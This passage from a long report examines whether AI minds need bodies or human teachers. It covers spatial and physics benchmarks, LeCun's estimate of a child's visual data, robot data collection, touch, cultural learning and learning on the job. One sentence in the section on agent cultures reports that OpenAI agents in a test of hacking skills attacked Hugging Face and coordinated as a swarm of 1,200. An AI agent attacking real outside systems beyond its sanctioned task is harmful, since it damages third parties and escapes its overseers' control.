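| Liu and colleagues, November | Imagined movements in simulated homes | 64.2% | 60.2% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Liu and colleagues, November | Imagined movements on real tables | 77.2% | 89.9% (GPT-6 Astra) |

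The scores in different rows aren't comparable with one another, because the tests differ in difficulty and in how they count a correct answer.

AI systems are particularly weak at measurement. On 500 spatial questions in *Ropedia Xperience 2* (2026), Astra was right more than 90 per cent of the time about height, depth and relative position, but only 27 per cent about distance. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, did slightly better overall, with 74.2 per cent against Astra's 71.8, so general progress in AI has apparently done little for this skill. The benchmark includes no human score, and many people would also struggle to judge a distance from a picture.

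### Watching and acting

Psychologists test what babies know about physics by showing them something impossible, such as a toy that vanishes behind a screen, and seeing whether they look longer. Researchers can run a similar test on a network that predicts video, by treating a large prediction error as surprise. In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025), Quentin Garrido, Yann LeCun and colleagues tested V-JEPA, a network that learns by filling in hidden parts of ordinary videos. On pairs of clips from a benchmark called IntPhys, its prediction error was larger for the impossible clip 98 per cent of the time. Versions trained on only a week of video still did better than chance.

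V-JEPA learned some intuitive physics by watching video, without a body or any control over the camera. How much it learned is uncertain, because a network may react to something in a test video other than the broken physical law. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) explains that a later benchmark, IntPhys 2, uses tightly controlled videos to rule out such shortcuts. It tests whether models recognize that objects persist, keep their properties, move along continuous paths and stay solid. When Florian Bordes and colleagues released it in 2025, most models scored close to chance, while people were nearly perfect.

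Measuring surprise over a whole scene causes another problem. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) addresses it by counting prediction errors only where and when the violation is visible. Models do much better when they have little to remember. *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (2026) uses pairs of images in which a hand acts on one or two objects, and tests whether a model can predict effects such as support and the transfer of force. Pass-or-fail accuracy on this test is already close to the maximum.

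A system does not learn where to look next by watching. *ESI-Bench* (2026) compares models that receive fixed views of a scene with models that choose their own movements through it. On its spatial segmentation tasks, Google's Gemini 3.1 got 3 per cent right from a single fixed view, 17 per cent when it chose its own movements, and 70 per cent when given ideal views. People scored 13, 63 and 70 per cent under the same conditions. On these tasks the model could interpret a good view as well as a person but was much worse at finding one. On questions about spatial relations, though, Gemini got only 47 per cent with ideal views, while people got 88.

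ARC-AGI-3 tests learning through action more directly. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that designs tests of general intelligence, released it in March 2026. Each environment is a small game played on a coloured grid without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by pressing keys and observing what changes. The score depends on how many actions the system takes compared with people, who can solve every environment.

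The best model at release, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent. In September 2026 the foundation reported 62.7 per cent for GPT-6 Astra on its standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. Astra scored 99.9 per cent with another harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working memory. The foundation treats the lower figure as the fair comparison with other models. It is unclear how much of the gain came from practice on similar games, but even the lower figure shows that a system without a body can learn unfamiliar rules by trying things out.

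This partly answers the worry based on the carried kittens, since Astra acts and doesn't merely watch. It also fits Ma and Narayanan's claim that an agent can learn about causes in any environment with stable rules. But the games don't require physical skill. The grid shows the player's surroundings exactly, and a key does the same thing every time under the same conditions. The player never has to handle a heavy or slippery object, or correct its grip while a cup is tipping over. A wrong move uses up a turn, and a company can run thousands of games at once, each faster than a person could play it. Success at ARC-AGI-3 is therefore weak evidence about whether the same system could learn to fold a shirt.

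### A four-year-old's eyes

LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, gave the best-known quantitative argument that text is not enough. In a social media post in March 2024, he estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours. The two optic nerves have about a million fibres each, and he assumed that each fibre carries ten bytes a second, or 20 megabytes a second for the pair. A large language model at the time learned from about 10 trillion tokens, which he counted as two bytes each. The totals are

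child: 16,000 × 3,600 × 20,000,000 ≈ 1.15 × 10^15 bytes

model: 10^13 × 2 = 2 × 10^13 bytes

The child has therefore received about 58 times as much data, which LeCun rounded to 50. The waking time works out to a reasonable eleven hours a day. Elsewhere in the post, he mistakenly put the bandwidth of vision at 16 million times that of reading. His figures of 20 megabytes a second for vision and 12 bytes a second for reading give about 1.7 million.

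The total depends heavily on the assumption that each fibre carries ten bytes a second. *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain* (Koch et al., 2006) used measurements from guinea pig retinas to estimate that a human eye sends roughly 10 million bits a second. That is 2.5 megabytes a second for two eyes, an eighth of LeCun's figure. In later talks, LeCun used one byte a second per fibre, and for the language model 30 trillion tokens of three bytes each. These figures give the child 1.15 × 10^14 bytes and the model 0.9 × 10^14, reducing the child's lead from 58-fold to less than 1.3-fold.

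Critics also object that most of those bytes are redundant. Both eyes see nearly the same scene, and a bedroom wall looks much the same from one second to the next. An ordinary compressed video stream runs at about a million bits a second. At that rate, 16,000 hours come to 7 × 10^12 bytes, about a third the size of the text in LeCun's first comparison, though the text would shrink under compression too.

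LeCun anticipated this objection, arguing that this kind of learning needs redundancy. He is right, because a network that learns by predicting missing parts of its data can learn nothing from pure noise, where no part helps predict another. But that doesn't mean a thousand hours of looking at the same bedroom teach a thousand times as much as one hour. How much a network can learn depends on how much new structure the data contain, which a count of bytes does not measure. Children who are blind from birth receive almost nothing through the optic nerves and still grow up to reason as well as other people, so most of those bytes can't be essential to intelligence.

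Experiments can test the argument better than arithmetic can. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* includes V-JEPA models trained on BabyView, a collection of videos from cameras worn by young children. Comparing them with models trained on other videos should indicate what a learner can gain from a child's visual experience and how much of that experience it needs.

Even if LeCun is right, AI systems would need sensory data, not necessarily a body. YouTube receives around 500 hours of new video a minute, or 16,000 hours in about half an hour. His comparison does support the weaker, practical claim about embodiment, because learning from text is very inefficient. By his estimate, a person would need about 100,000 years to read the language model's training text. A machine can process it much faster, so the inefficiency increases the computing power and electricity needed more than the time.

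### Missing bodies or missing data

Astra's results on real tables refute the claim that no system can reach human-level performance at a physical or spatial task without a body. GPT-4's ratings had already shown that a model can predict much of what people say about touch. Both models depended on text and pictures made by people with bodies. That dependence matters for making the first mind, but the records already exist, and each new model can reuse them. The results do not show that a mind without a body could match people at everything, and several suggest that present models could not.

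The remaining gaps may exist because some knowledge can only be learned with a body. Or people may seldom write that knowledge down, as Xu and colleagues suggest for movement, and a model could learn it from other data. If so, more video, simulation or human feedback should close the gaps. Such data has largely closed the gap for imagined movements in simulated rooms and partly closed it for word ratings, but has closed it less for estimates of distance.

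The tests provide little evidence about movement. Rating how much kicking involves the foot is a different skill from kicking a ball, and none of these experiments required a model to control anything with weight. The objection is therefore much weaker for spatial reasoning, but the part about motor skills remains largely untested here.

Copying a model doesn't fill any remaining gaps in what it has learned, because every copy has the same gaps. If ten thousand copies all misjudged whether a machine would fit through a factory door, one person with a tape measure could correct them all. Models from different companies often share gaps too. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, when at least five models failed on the same question, typically about 80 per cent of them failed for the same reason.

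## How fast machines can gather physical experience

Even if the critics are right that no mind can learn to handle objects without a great deal of experience, a machine could gather that experience faster than a child, who needs twenty years to collect twenty years of it. The machine can draw on many robots at once, on simulations, or on recordings of people's lives.

### Twenty years in fourteen hours

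Someone who is awake for 16 hours a day has

20 × 365 × 16 = 116,800

waking hours in twenty years. Ten thousand robots that each work 20 hours a day, with four hours left for charging and repairs, collect 200,000 hours a day between them. They pass 116,800 in about 14 hours. If each robot cost $30,000, the price in Binder's example, the fleet would cost $300 million.

Developers can pool the robots' hours of experience by training one network on recordings from every robot and then loading its weights onto all of them.

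### Robots, and people with grippers

In an early example from 2016, Sergey Levine and colleagues at Google had up to 14 robot arms practise picking objects out of bins. The arms made about 800,000 attempts over two months, and a single network learned from all of them which movements were likely to succeed.

Trial and error on real robots is hard to scale, because grippers wear down, objects break or roll out of reach, and someone has to put things back. If each of 10,000 working robots needed one minute of help an hour, about 167 people would have to be helping at all times. Many laboratories use teleoperation instead, in which a person steers the robot through a task and a network learns to imitate the recorded movements. The robot then gains experience no faster than someone can steer it. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), a report from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, describes this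 method as slow and costly, and its data as repetitive.

Xiaomi's researchers collected most of their data without robots. People used handheld grippers fitted with cameras to record more than 100,000 hours of work in homes, shops, offices and factories. Another AI model took about two weeks to describe every clip in words. The researchers then used about 10,000 hours of further recordings, mostly from real robots, to adapt the network to robot arms and ordinary instructions.

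Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reports that the company had 270,000 hours of such recordings in November 2025 and was adding more than 10,000 a week. At that rate, 116,800 hours take less than twelve weeks to collect, and 250 people working forty hours a week could supply them in that time. By April 2026 Generalist AI had over half a million hours. Its basic training uses only recordings from cheap devices that people wear while they work, so the experience comes from existing human bodies and none of the data comes from robots.

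The main weakness of this method is that a camera and a position tracker record where a gripper went but not how hard it squeezed.

### Practice in simulation

A neural network can practise in a simulator, a program that calculates how a robot and the objects around it would move. The network controls a simulated robot, receives a score for each attempt, and adjusts its behaviour to score higher. A company can run thousands of simulated robots at once, and they don't wear out. In 2018 OpenAI trained a network to turn a block in a simulated hand, gathering about a hundred years of practice in 50 hours. At that rate, gathering 116,800 hours of practice would take less than seven hours.

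The same network can fail when it has to control a real hand. No simulator gets friction, soft rubber and slack tendons exactly right, and a network can come to rely on the simulator's errors. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) describes how OpenAI's researchers dealt with this. They constantly varied the simulated cube's size, the friction and even gravity, and widened the variations as the network improved, so that the real world would be like one more variation.

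The network trained for about 13,000 simulated years, nearly a thousand times the 116,800 hours. The real hand then solved the cube in 60 per cent of attempts from an easier scramble and 20 per cent from the hardest ones. A conventional program worked out which faces to turn, so the network only had to learn how to move the fingers.

Simulation works better when contact is simple. Walking is easier to simulate than buttoning a shirt because a walking robot mostly touches the floor, while a hand working a button touches cloth, thread and plastic in many places at once. Ai, Dai and colleagues trained one network to walk with about a thousand simulated bodies, including humanoids and robots with four or six legs. The network then controlled real robots without further training, even after the researchers had changed the limits of some joints.

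AI models can also generate the practice data. Nvidia used synthetic data to develop a robot model called GR00T N1.5 in 36 hours, and estimates that collecting the data by hand would have taken nearly three months, about sixty times as long. However, synthetic data repeat any mistakes in the model that produced them.

Ma and Narayanan answer the objection that digital environments carry too little information to stand in for reality by calling this a practical limit rather than a theoretical one. They are probably right, but practical limits determine how long it takes to develop the first mind.

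### Prediction learned from video

Video is far more plentiful than robot data. Assran, Bardes and colleagues tested how much of a robot's training can come from video in *V-JEPA 2* (2025). They first trained a larger version of V-JEPA on more than a million hours of internet video. The network predicts an abstract summary of the hidden parts of a scene, so it can ignore details such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree. LeCun, who was on the team, had calculated that a child is awake for 16,000 hours in its first four years. A million hours is more than sixty times as long.

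Like the carried kittens, a network that only watches does not learn what its own movements would do. The researchers therefore trained a second network on less than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm, about four days of a person's waking life. This network learned to predict how a scene changes after a given movement. The researchers give the arm a task by showing the system a picture of the goal. The system predicts the results of 800 possible movements, refines the most promising ones over ten rounds and carries out the best one. Then it looks again and repeats the process.

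Assran and colleagues ran the same weights on robot arms in two laboratories that had contributed no training data. They compared the system with Octo, a network that had first learned from more than a million recorded robot movements. Each system attempted each task 20 times, so the percentages are rough.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a given point | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
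| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

The system had learned a useful amount from watching, but it was slow. It needed 16 seconds to plan each movement, so picking up and placing an object, which could take 18 movements, required nearly five minutes of planning. It also needed pictures of the intermediate steps, because its predictions became less accurate the further ahead it predicted. The researchers tried several camera positions before they found one that worked well.

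A video of a box does not show how heavy it is. Nvidia's *What Is a World Action Model?* adds that training on 2D video can leave a robot poor at judging depth, so it reaches too far or not far enough.

Video can also help build simulators. VentureBeat reports that researchers led by Nvidia used 44,000 hours of first-person video to train DreamDojo, a model that predicts how the physical world will respond to a robot. Such a model learns how cloth and water behave from real examples, so its errors should differ from those of a simulator based on equations. It still lacks information that the cameras didn't record.

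### What more data buys

The main result of the past year is that robot models improve steadily with more human data. *EgoScale* (2026) describes a model trained on more than 20,000 hours of first-person video. Each doubling of the data reduced its error in predicting people's movements by about the same amount, with no levelling off by 20,000 hours. Models with lower error also performed better on real robots. Nvidia applied the method to GR00T N1.7, whose predecessor was trained on only a few thousand hours of teleoperation.

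Generalist AI found a similar pattern in its own data and described it with the formula

*L*(*D*) = (*D*_c / *D*)^α

where *L* is the error, *D* is the number of recorded movements, and *D*_c and α are constants that depend on the task. If α were 0.2, for example, halving the error would take 32 times as much data. Progress is predictable on this formula, but it continues at a steady pace only if the supply of data keeps multiplying.

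Xiaomi's researchers trained a network on different amounts of data, up to 20,000 hours. With 5,000 hours or less, the network began to memorise its examples and got worse at predicting new ones. Adding data helped more than enlarging the network. In tests on real robots in unfamiliar places, more data raised the success rate from about 25 to 75 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Xiaomi-Robotics-1 shows that more data beats bigger models*. The full model also learned four difficult new tasks from an average of less than ten hours of examples each. It succeeded at these tasks 75 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for a rival model called π0.5.

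Generalist AI reports the highest success rates. On simple tasks that the company selected, networks without the basic training succeeded 19 per cent of the time on average, compared with 64 per cent for the company's 2025 model and 99 per cent for its 2026 model, GEN-1. GEN-1 needed about an hour of robot data for each task and folded 200 boxes in a row without help. The company acknowledges that success rates on other tasks it tried did not reach 99 per cent.

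In August 2026, Dyna Robotics (2026) announced a model trained on more than a million hours of first-person video. The company says more of this training raised the success rate on precise manufacturing tasks from 20 per cent to between 80 and 90 per cent.

| Data | Hours | Multiples of 116,800 |
|---|---|---|
| *EgoScale*, first-person video | over 20,000 | 0.2 |
| DreamDojo, first-person video | 44,000 | 0.4 |
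| *Xiaomi-Robotics-1*, handheld grippers | over 100,000 | 0.9 |
| Generalist AI, devices worn by people | over 500,000 | 4.3 |
| Dyna Robotics, first-person video | over 1,000,000 | 8.6 |

These companies sell robots or robot software, and they reported most of the figures themselves. Even if the figures are accurate, they do not suggest that a robot learns as much from an hour of recording as a person learns from an hour of life. Dyna's model was trained on more than eight times as many hours of experience as a twenty-year-old has had, and it still fails at least one attempt in ten on those manufacturing tasks. Repetition in the data may explain much of the gap. Generalist AI found that the quality and variety of its data mattered more than the quantity.

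### Lessons that build on one another

The 14-hour calculation also assumes that one hour of practice by each of ten thousand robots is equal to ten thousand successive hours by one robot. A child learns to grasp before learning to pour, and to pour before learning to cook. Ten thousand robots that start with the same weights are all beginners during the first hour, so together they record ten thousand hours of beginner practice. Before the robots can practise something harder, the developers have to retrain the network, test it and load it back onto them.

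This waiting time is easy to add. Let *H* be the hours of experience required, *F* the hours the fleet collects in a day, *K* the number of rounds of practice that must follow one another, and *d* the days needed to retrain and test after each round. The total time in days is then

*T* = *H* / *F* + *Kd*

A fleet of 10,000 robots would gather the required experience in 0.58 days (*H* / *F*). If the skills required 50 rounds and each took a week, the total time *T* would be nearly a year. Doubling the fleet would save seven hours, while halving the time per round would save almost six months.

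Nobody knows how many rounds a mind with human-level skill would need, but some could be short. Generalist AI says its computers can process about 60,000 hours (6.85 years) of recordings a day, so they could get through 116,800 hours in two days. In a simulator, the network can update its weights while it practises, which removes most of the delay between rounds. Testing on real robots would probably take longer than the training.

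Other delays come from physical processes that adding robots doesn't speed up. Ten thousand robots can watch ten thousand loaves rise, but each loaf takes as long as it would for a single baker. Recordings gathered in 14 hours can't show a weld cracking after three winters or a hip healing over several months. A simulator can speed up such processes only if its designers understand them well enough to write down the rules. People have been filming buildings, crops and patients for decades, so a mind that could read and watch the existing records would have to wait only for what nobody had recorded.

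### The sense of touch

Brooks, who argued in 1991 that AI should begin with sensing and moving, doubts that companies are collecting the right kind of data. In September 2025 he predicted in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that the first profitable humanoid robots with even minimal dexterity were more than ten years away.

He describes an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden, in which a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. After an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips, she fumbles with the matches and takes four times as long. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light pressure, with about a thousand in each fingertip. Muscles and tendons also sense force, but a video of hands at work records none of these signals.

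Machines learned from large amounts of data to recognise speech and images and to write text, and robot companies hope to repeat that success with movement. Brooks replies that in each case engineers started with a signal that people had already learned to record and transmit. Telephone engineers had worked out which parts of a sound listeners need, and writing had turned speech into symbols. No comparable technology exists for storing touch and playing it back. He also suspects that the robots are learning the wrong thing. Most systems learn which movement to make in response to what their sensors detect at that moment, whereas people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it.

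Several readers objected in the comments. One pointed out that sceptics had said much the same about language, and Brooks admits in the essay that language models did without the grounding that everyone had expected them to need. Another reader mentioned a woman born without a sense of touch who works as a law clerk. Brooks answered that her dexterity is very different from other people's. A person without touch, for instance, cannot pick the right object out of a bag without looking. The woman in the experiment did eventually light her match, though, so touch may matter more for speed and reliability than for doing the task at all.

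Companies have since announced results that seem to contradict Brooks. In May 2026 Genesis AI (2026) claimed human-level manipulation and released a promotional video of its robots cracking an egg with one hand and solving a Rubik's Cube in the air, but the video does not show how often they fail. GEN-1's success rates are better evidence, but Brooks had already granted that robots can fold T-shirts by pinching and looking. Dyna reports that a pair of five-fingered hands twisted the cap off a bottle after only 13 minutes of training data. That result is harder to reconcile with his view, but it is a single case.

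The closest test of Brooks's match-striking example came in November 2026. The robot maker ROBOTERA (2026) reported that Nvidia's GR00T 2, controlling two of the company's hands, could strike a match, light a lamp and put the match in water 75 per cent of the time. People had demonstrated the task while wearing an exoskeleton that recorded the force at their fingertips. If Brooks thought match-striking would take many years, he was too pessimistic, but the result also supports his claim that robots need data about force.

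Brooks's forecast about a profitable humanoid has not yet been settled. Dyna says robots running its earlier model already work in hotels, restaurants and laundromats, but a robot can do such work without being humanoid or profitable. In March 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the remaining problem "a few-years-away problem", according to Scientific American. Nvidia sells chips that many robot developers use, and Brooks runs a company that makes wheeled warehouse robots, so both have a commercial interest in the answer.

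If Brooks is right, the delay comes mainly from inventing good sensors and learning how to use their signals. That could take years of research, and a larger fleet would not help much. But once a suitable glove existed, ten thousand people could wear one, and touch data would accumulate as quickly as video does now.

### One download, many bodies

What one robot learns can reach the others almost immediately. Xiaomi's largest model, with only a hundredth as many weights as Mistral Large 4, is small enough for every robot in a fleet to receive it on the same day.

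A model trained on one kind of body needs some adjustment to control another. Nvidia says 10 to 20 minutes of video is enough for a new robot in some cases, though transfer between very different bodies remains an open problem. The adjustment is needed for each design, so a thousand identical robots should need it only once. Small differences can still matter. With the same weights, V-JEPA 2 placed the box correctly in 80 per cent of attempts in one laboratory and 50 per cent in the other.

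Developers can reuse the recordings too. Generalist AI trained GEN-1 from scratch on a collection it had been building since before the previous model. Reading half a million hours at the company's stated speed takes a little over eight days, so developers can train a new model without waiting for anyone to repeat the experience. They would have to wait if the model needed a new kind of data, such as touch, or practice at tasks that earlier models could not attempt.

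Building robots is much slower. ROBOTERA limited the first release of its new hand to 40 units, and Brooks says that no one has yet made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for real industrial work. He also doesn't expect robot prices to fall the way computer prices did, because robots have to lift real loads. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that Brooks told an audience such machines might become four times cheaper. Even if robots helped to build more robots and their number doubled every year, a fleet of 10,000 would take nearly seven years to reach a million.

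## Whether each mind must learn from other people and on the job

A fleet of robots can gain experience quickly because anyone can buy more cups and drawers for them to handle. Human teachers are scarcer, and nobody can speed them up. Blue Gamma had this problem in Chiang's novella. If every copy had to grow up among people, the number of people willing to raise one would limit the population of digital minds.

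### Copying the wrong way to use a rake

In a 1993 experiment, the psychologist Michael Tomasello and two colleagues showed chimpanzees and two-year-old children how to use a rake to pull in something out of reach. Some demonstrations were efficient and others were clumsy. The children copied whichever method they saw. The chimpanzees learned that the rake was useful, then worked out their own way of using it.

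Tomasello argues in *The Cultural Origins of Human Cognition* (1999) that faithful copying helps a group over generations, even though the chimpanzees' approach looks cleverer. A group that preserves a method can improve it instead of reinventing it. He calls this the ratchet effect. He thinks a child who grew up alone on a desert island would reason much as an ape does.

Esther Herrmann, Tomasello and colleagues (2007) gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees and 105 children aged about two and a half. On questions about space, quantity and cause, both groups got about 68 per cent right. On tests of social learning, communication and reading intentions, the children got about 74 per cent right and the chimpanzees about half that.

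The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that people are not clever enough to survive by working things out for themselves. One of his examples is the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills, who in 1861 ran out of supplies in the Australian interior, where the Yandruwandha people lived well. The explorers ate flour made from nardoo, a local fern, but left out steps that the Yandruwandha used to make it safe. They wasted away despite eating their fill, probably because an enzyme in the fern destroyed their vitamin B1.

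Bitter manioc, a root crop that contains cyanide, shows why individual reasoning may not help. Tukanoan women in the Amazon spend days grating, washing and boiling it. Boiling alone removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate sickness, but the remaining poison can take years to cause visible harm. A clever cook who tested which steps were necessary would probably drop the ones that prevent this slow poisoning, and so would a machine that learned by trial and error from the next day's results.

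Henrich also thinks culture grows richer when more minds can learn from one another. In an experiment he ran with Michael Muthukrishna and others, people reproduced a picture in an image editor and wrote instructions for learners in the next round. Learners with instructions from five predecessors improved greatly over ten rounds, while those with one predecessor did not. A large population of copies should therefore have an advantage, provided they have different things to teach one another. *Limits to Learning* applies Henrich's work to AI and concludes that data limits intelligence in brains and machines alike.

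### Einstein at the patent office

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, used related ideas to argue against the intelligence explosion in a 2017 essay, and restated his case two years later in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *François Chollet*. He thinks intelligence arises from a brain, a body and an environment together, so improving the brain alone soon leaves one of the others as the bottleneck. Believers in an explosion, he says, treat intelligence as a property of the brain alone.

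Chollet gives the example of Einstein, who might have remained a patent clerk if he had not met a big problem at the right time. Chollet suspects that many people of similar talent never meet such a problem. He adds that much of human intelligence lies outside the head, in notes, books, programs and institutions. Large problems are beyond any one person, and civilisation solves them through a network of people and everything they have written and built.

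Chollet uses science as his test case because it already improves itself. Discoveries lead to better instruments and computers, which lead to more discoveries. Yet he thinks science consumes exponentially growing resources to make steady progress. He cites work by Michael Nielsen in which experts' ratings of the importance of past discoveries showed no acceleration. Later researchers have more to read and more colleagues to coordinate with, and their predecessors have already run the cheap experiments.

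This argument is strongest against Good's single machine. A population of copies with libraries, tools and a way to communicate is itself a network of brains, so Chollet's view of intelligence gives a reason to expect more from ten thousand copies than from one very clever machine. Their owner could also put them to work on thousands of problems, creating more of the matches between mind and problem that made Einstein famous. Chollet accepts that a process can speed up its own improvement, but expects friction to grow just as fast. He calls this an intuition, not a proof, and estimates of the returns parameter *r* cluster near 1, which does not settle whether he is right.

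### What people never wrote down

The simplest reply to all three writers is that a language model learns a great deal of culture in training, before anyone uses it. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Dwarkesh Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens by adulthood. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. A model trained on 20 trillion gets as much language as 100,000 people do by adulthood.

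The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik accepts part of this reply. In the podcast episode *What if AI is not actually intelligent?*, she discusses a paper she wrote with Henry Farrell, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans. They argue that large models are a cultural and social technology, like writing or libraries, and that people should stop thinking of them as intelligent agents. Even so, a system that, like a library, transmits culture can supply much of what Burke and Wills lacked.

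Scaruffi (2018), drawing on Gopnik's earlier work, objects in *Intelligence is not Artificial* that "a machine is born adult", whereas children become intelligent by imagining how things might be otherwise and trying to change people's minds. He calls it a big unknown whether intelligence can develop without a childhood. Training may or may not be an adequate substitute, but once it has produced one capable adult mind, every copy has the advantage of starting as an adult.

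Text also leaves things out. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories trying to build a new kind of laser, and found that none had succeeded using published papers alone. Those that succeeded had been in contact with people who already had a working one. The builders had left some important details unmentioned because they didn't think them worth mentioning or didn't know they knew them. A population of digital minds that wants to run a chip plant will need a lot of this kind of know-how.

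AI companies now pay people to teach their models job skills. Patel says each skill takes hundreds of human experts, who produce worked examples, write marking guides and explain their reasoning. Even polishing a Word document has its own specialists. This is a very inefficient way to teach, but the company can reuse the lessons. If 300 experts spent 100 hours each on a skill and a million copies then used it, that would be less than two minutes of human teaching per copy. Rivals can get some of these skills more cheaply by training on the finished model's answers.

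This works for know-how that experts can put into words or demonstrate on camera. To learn the rest, the model has to work alongside people who have the skill, as the successful laser builders did.

### Ten thousand students, one set of weights

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks machines have a much better way of learning from one another than people do. Every brain is wired differently, so the strengths of one person's connections would be useless in another's brain. People have to teach through words and demonstrations instead, and Hinton estimates that a sentence carries only about a hundred bits.

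Digital copies have the same wiring. Suppose *n* copies start with the same weights, *w*, and study different material. Copy *i* calculates *g*_i, a small change to the weights that would reduce its errors. Every copy then applies the average change:

*w* → *w* + (*g*_1 + *g*_2 + … + *g*_n) / *n*

The copies stay identical, and each has learned something from what the others studied. Hinton compares them to ten thousand people who all know whatever any one of them learns. For a model the size of Mistral Large 4, at one byte per weight, a single exchange carries as many bits as 84 billion sentences, though very few of those bits are new knowledge.

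AI companies already train large models this way on thousands of chips, but the copies stay synchronized by exchanging changes after every small batch of material. Copies that work apart for months are harder to merge. If one has learned hospital routines and another contract law, they may have changed the same weight in opposite directions, and the average may suit neither job.

Machines can train separately for a while and still combine what they learn. In *DiLoCo* (2023), Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind had eight groups of machines train separately for 500 steps between exchanges. The resulting model performed as well as one whose machines shared updates at every step. However, all eight groups were learning to predict the same kind of text, so what they learned was much easier to combine than what eight minds would learn in separate careers.

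A developer who can't merge the weights of separate instances can pool the records of what each one read, tried and got wrong, then train one model on all of them, as robot companies do with their recordings. This takes another round of training and the consent of the customers whose data it uses, so it takes weeks or months to share what the instances learned.

### A culture of copies

Copies can also teach one another in words, as people do. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a test of hacking skills attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms* describes how 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages through a shared board. Agents became leaders because of the information they found and shared, without anyone appointing them.

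The agents spread information well, but a ratchet also requires later generations to keep what earlier ones discovered and build on it. One test of one group could not show whether copies can do that. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* reports that the writer Ramez Naam thinks swarms are less effective than many people believe. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan worries that ideas become alike when everyone uses the same or similar models, though he suspects it is too early to tell whether this is hurting AI-led research.

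Copies that learn only from one another can get worse. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained each generation of a small language model on text written by the previous generation. Rare facts and phrases disappeared first, and mistakes accumulated. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Later work found that keeping the original human text in the training data largely prevents the collapse.

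Copies also learn better when something can prove them wrong. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, with no human games to learn from. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports that this took only four hours. AlphaZero's errors did not spread because the rules of chess determine who has won. Copies can therefore develop a culture without human teachers in chess, mathematics and much of programming, but in law, management or cooking with manioc they could easily agree on something false.

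### The saxophone lesson

Human employees keep learning after they start work, and Patel doubts that current AI systems can do the same. In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), he describes spending more than a hundred hours trying to get language models to help produce his show by doing tasks such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips. He rated their work five out of ten. His human editors improved by noticing many small things about his taste and audience, but the models did not.

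Patel compares using such a model to teaching the saxophone to a series of students. When the first student makes a mistake, the teacher sends her away and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes, tries to play Charlie Parker and fails, so the teacher adds to the notes. No set of notes would let a beginner play well on the first attempt.

He acknowledges that models learn within a session. After he rewrote several of a model's paragraphs, it began to make good suggestions, but it lost this understanding when the session ended. A written summary preserves only part of it. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, would sometimes undo a hard-won improvement because its summary of earlier work left out the reason for the improvement.

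Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that AI learning differs from human learning only in degree. People notice when something goes well or badly and adjust, and developers could train models on the same kind of signal. Current models are worse than people at judging their own work and learn less from each example, but they are improving at both. He also thought some ordinary further training would solve Patel's podcast problems if companies made such training easy to use.

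Patel expects copying to have a much larger effect once models can learn on the job. Copies of a model would learn every kind of work at once and combine what they learned, so the model might become superintelligent without further advances in algorithms. Greenblatt notes that this would take longer if learning from few examples required a lot of computing.

### Files, contexts and weights

Developers can preserve what an instance learns in three ways, which differ in how well they keep a skill and how many copies the same hardware can run.

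The simplest way to pass on what an instance has learned is a memory file. The instance writes notes, and a program later inserts the relevant ones into the text that another instance reads. According to Pathways AI, present systems rely entirely on such methods, which can be clumsy. For example, Claude may end an answer about fruit flies by relating it to the user's job search. Copying a file takes almost no effort, but it has the same weakness as the saxophone notes.

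A longer context lets an instance keep the whole experience in its working memory. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026) describes the argument that if a new employee takes six months to become useful, a model that could hold six months of work in its context might never need to change its weights. GPT-6 Astra learned within its context to play the games in ARC-AGI-3, a test from the foundation that Chollet co-founded.

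At Patel's rate of 2,000 words an hour, six months of work, or about a thousand hours, contthe equivalent of two million words, or about 2.7 million tokens. By Epoch AI's figures for Kimi K2.6, the cache for that much text takes about 94 gigabytes. A GB200 rack would have room for fewer than 140 such instances, compared with the 11,400 it could run on short requests. If all the instances began with the same six months, the rack could store the cache for those months once. A 100-gigabit link could send that cache to another rack in less than eight seconds, so a second worker would not need another six months to learn the job.

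The remaining way for a model to learn on the job is to update its weights, perhaps every night. This comes closest to human learning and needs no extra context, but instances that learn different things can no longer share one set of weights. If each instance of Kimi K2.6 needed its own 500-gigabyte set, at most 26 would fit on a rack. Developers can reduce the memory needed by leaving the main weights unchanged and training a small add-on for each workplace. An add-on one hundredth the size of the model would take five gigabytes, and about 2,500 would fit on a rack.

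### Learning without forgetting

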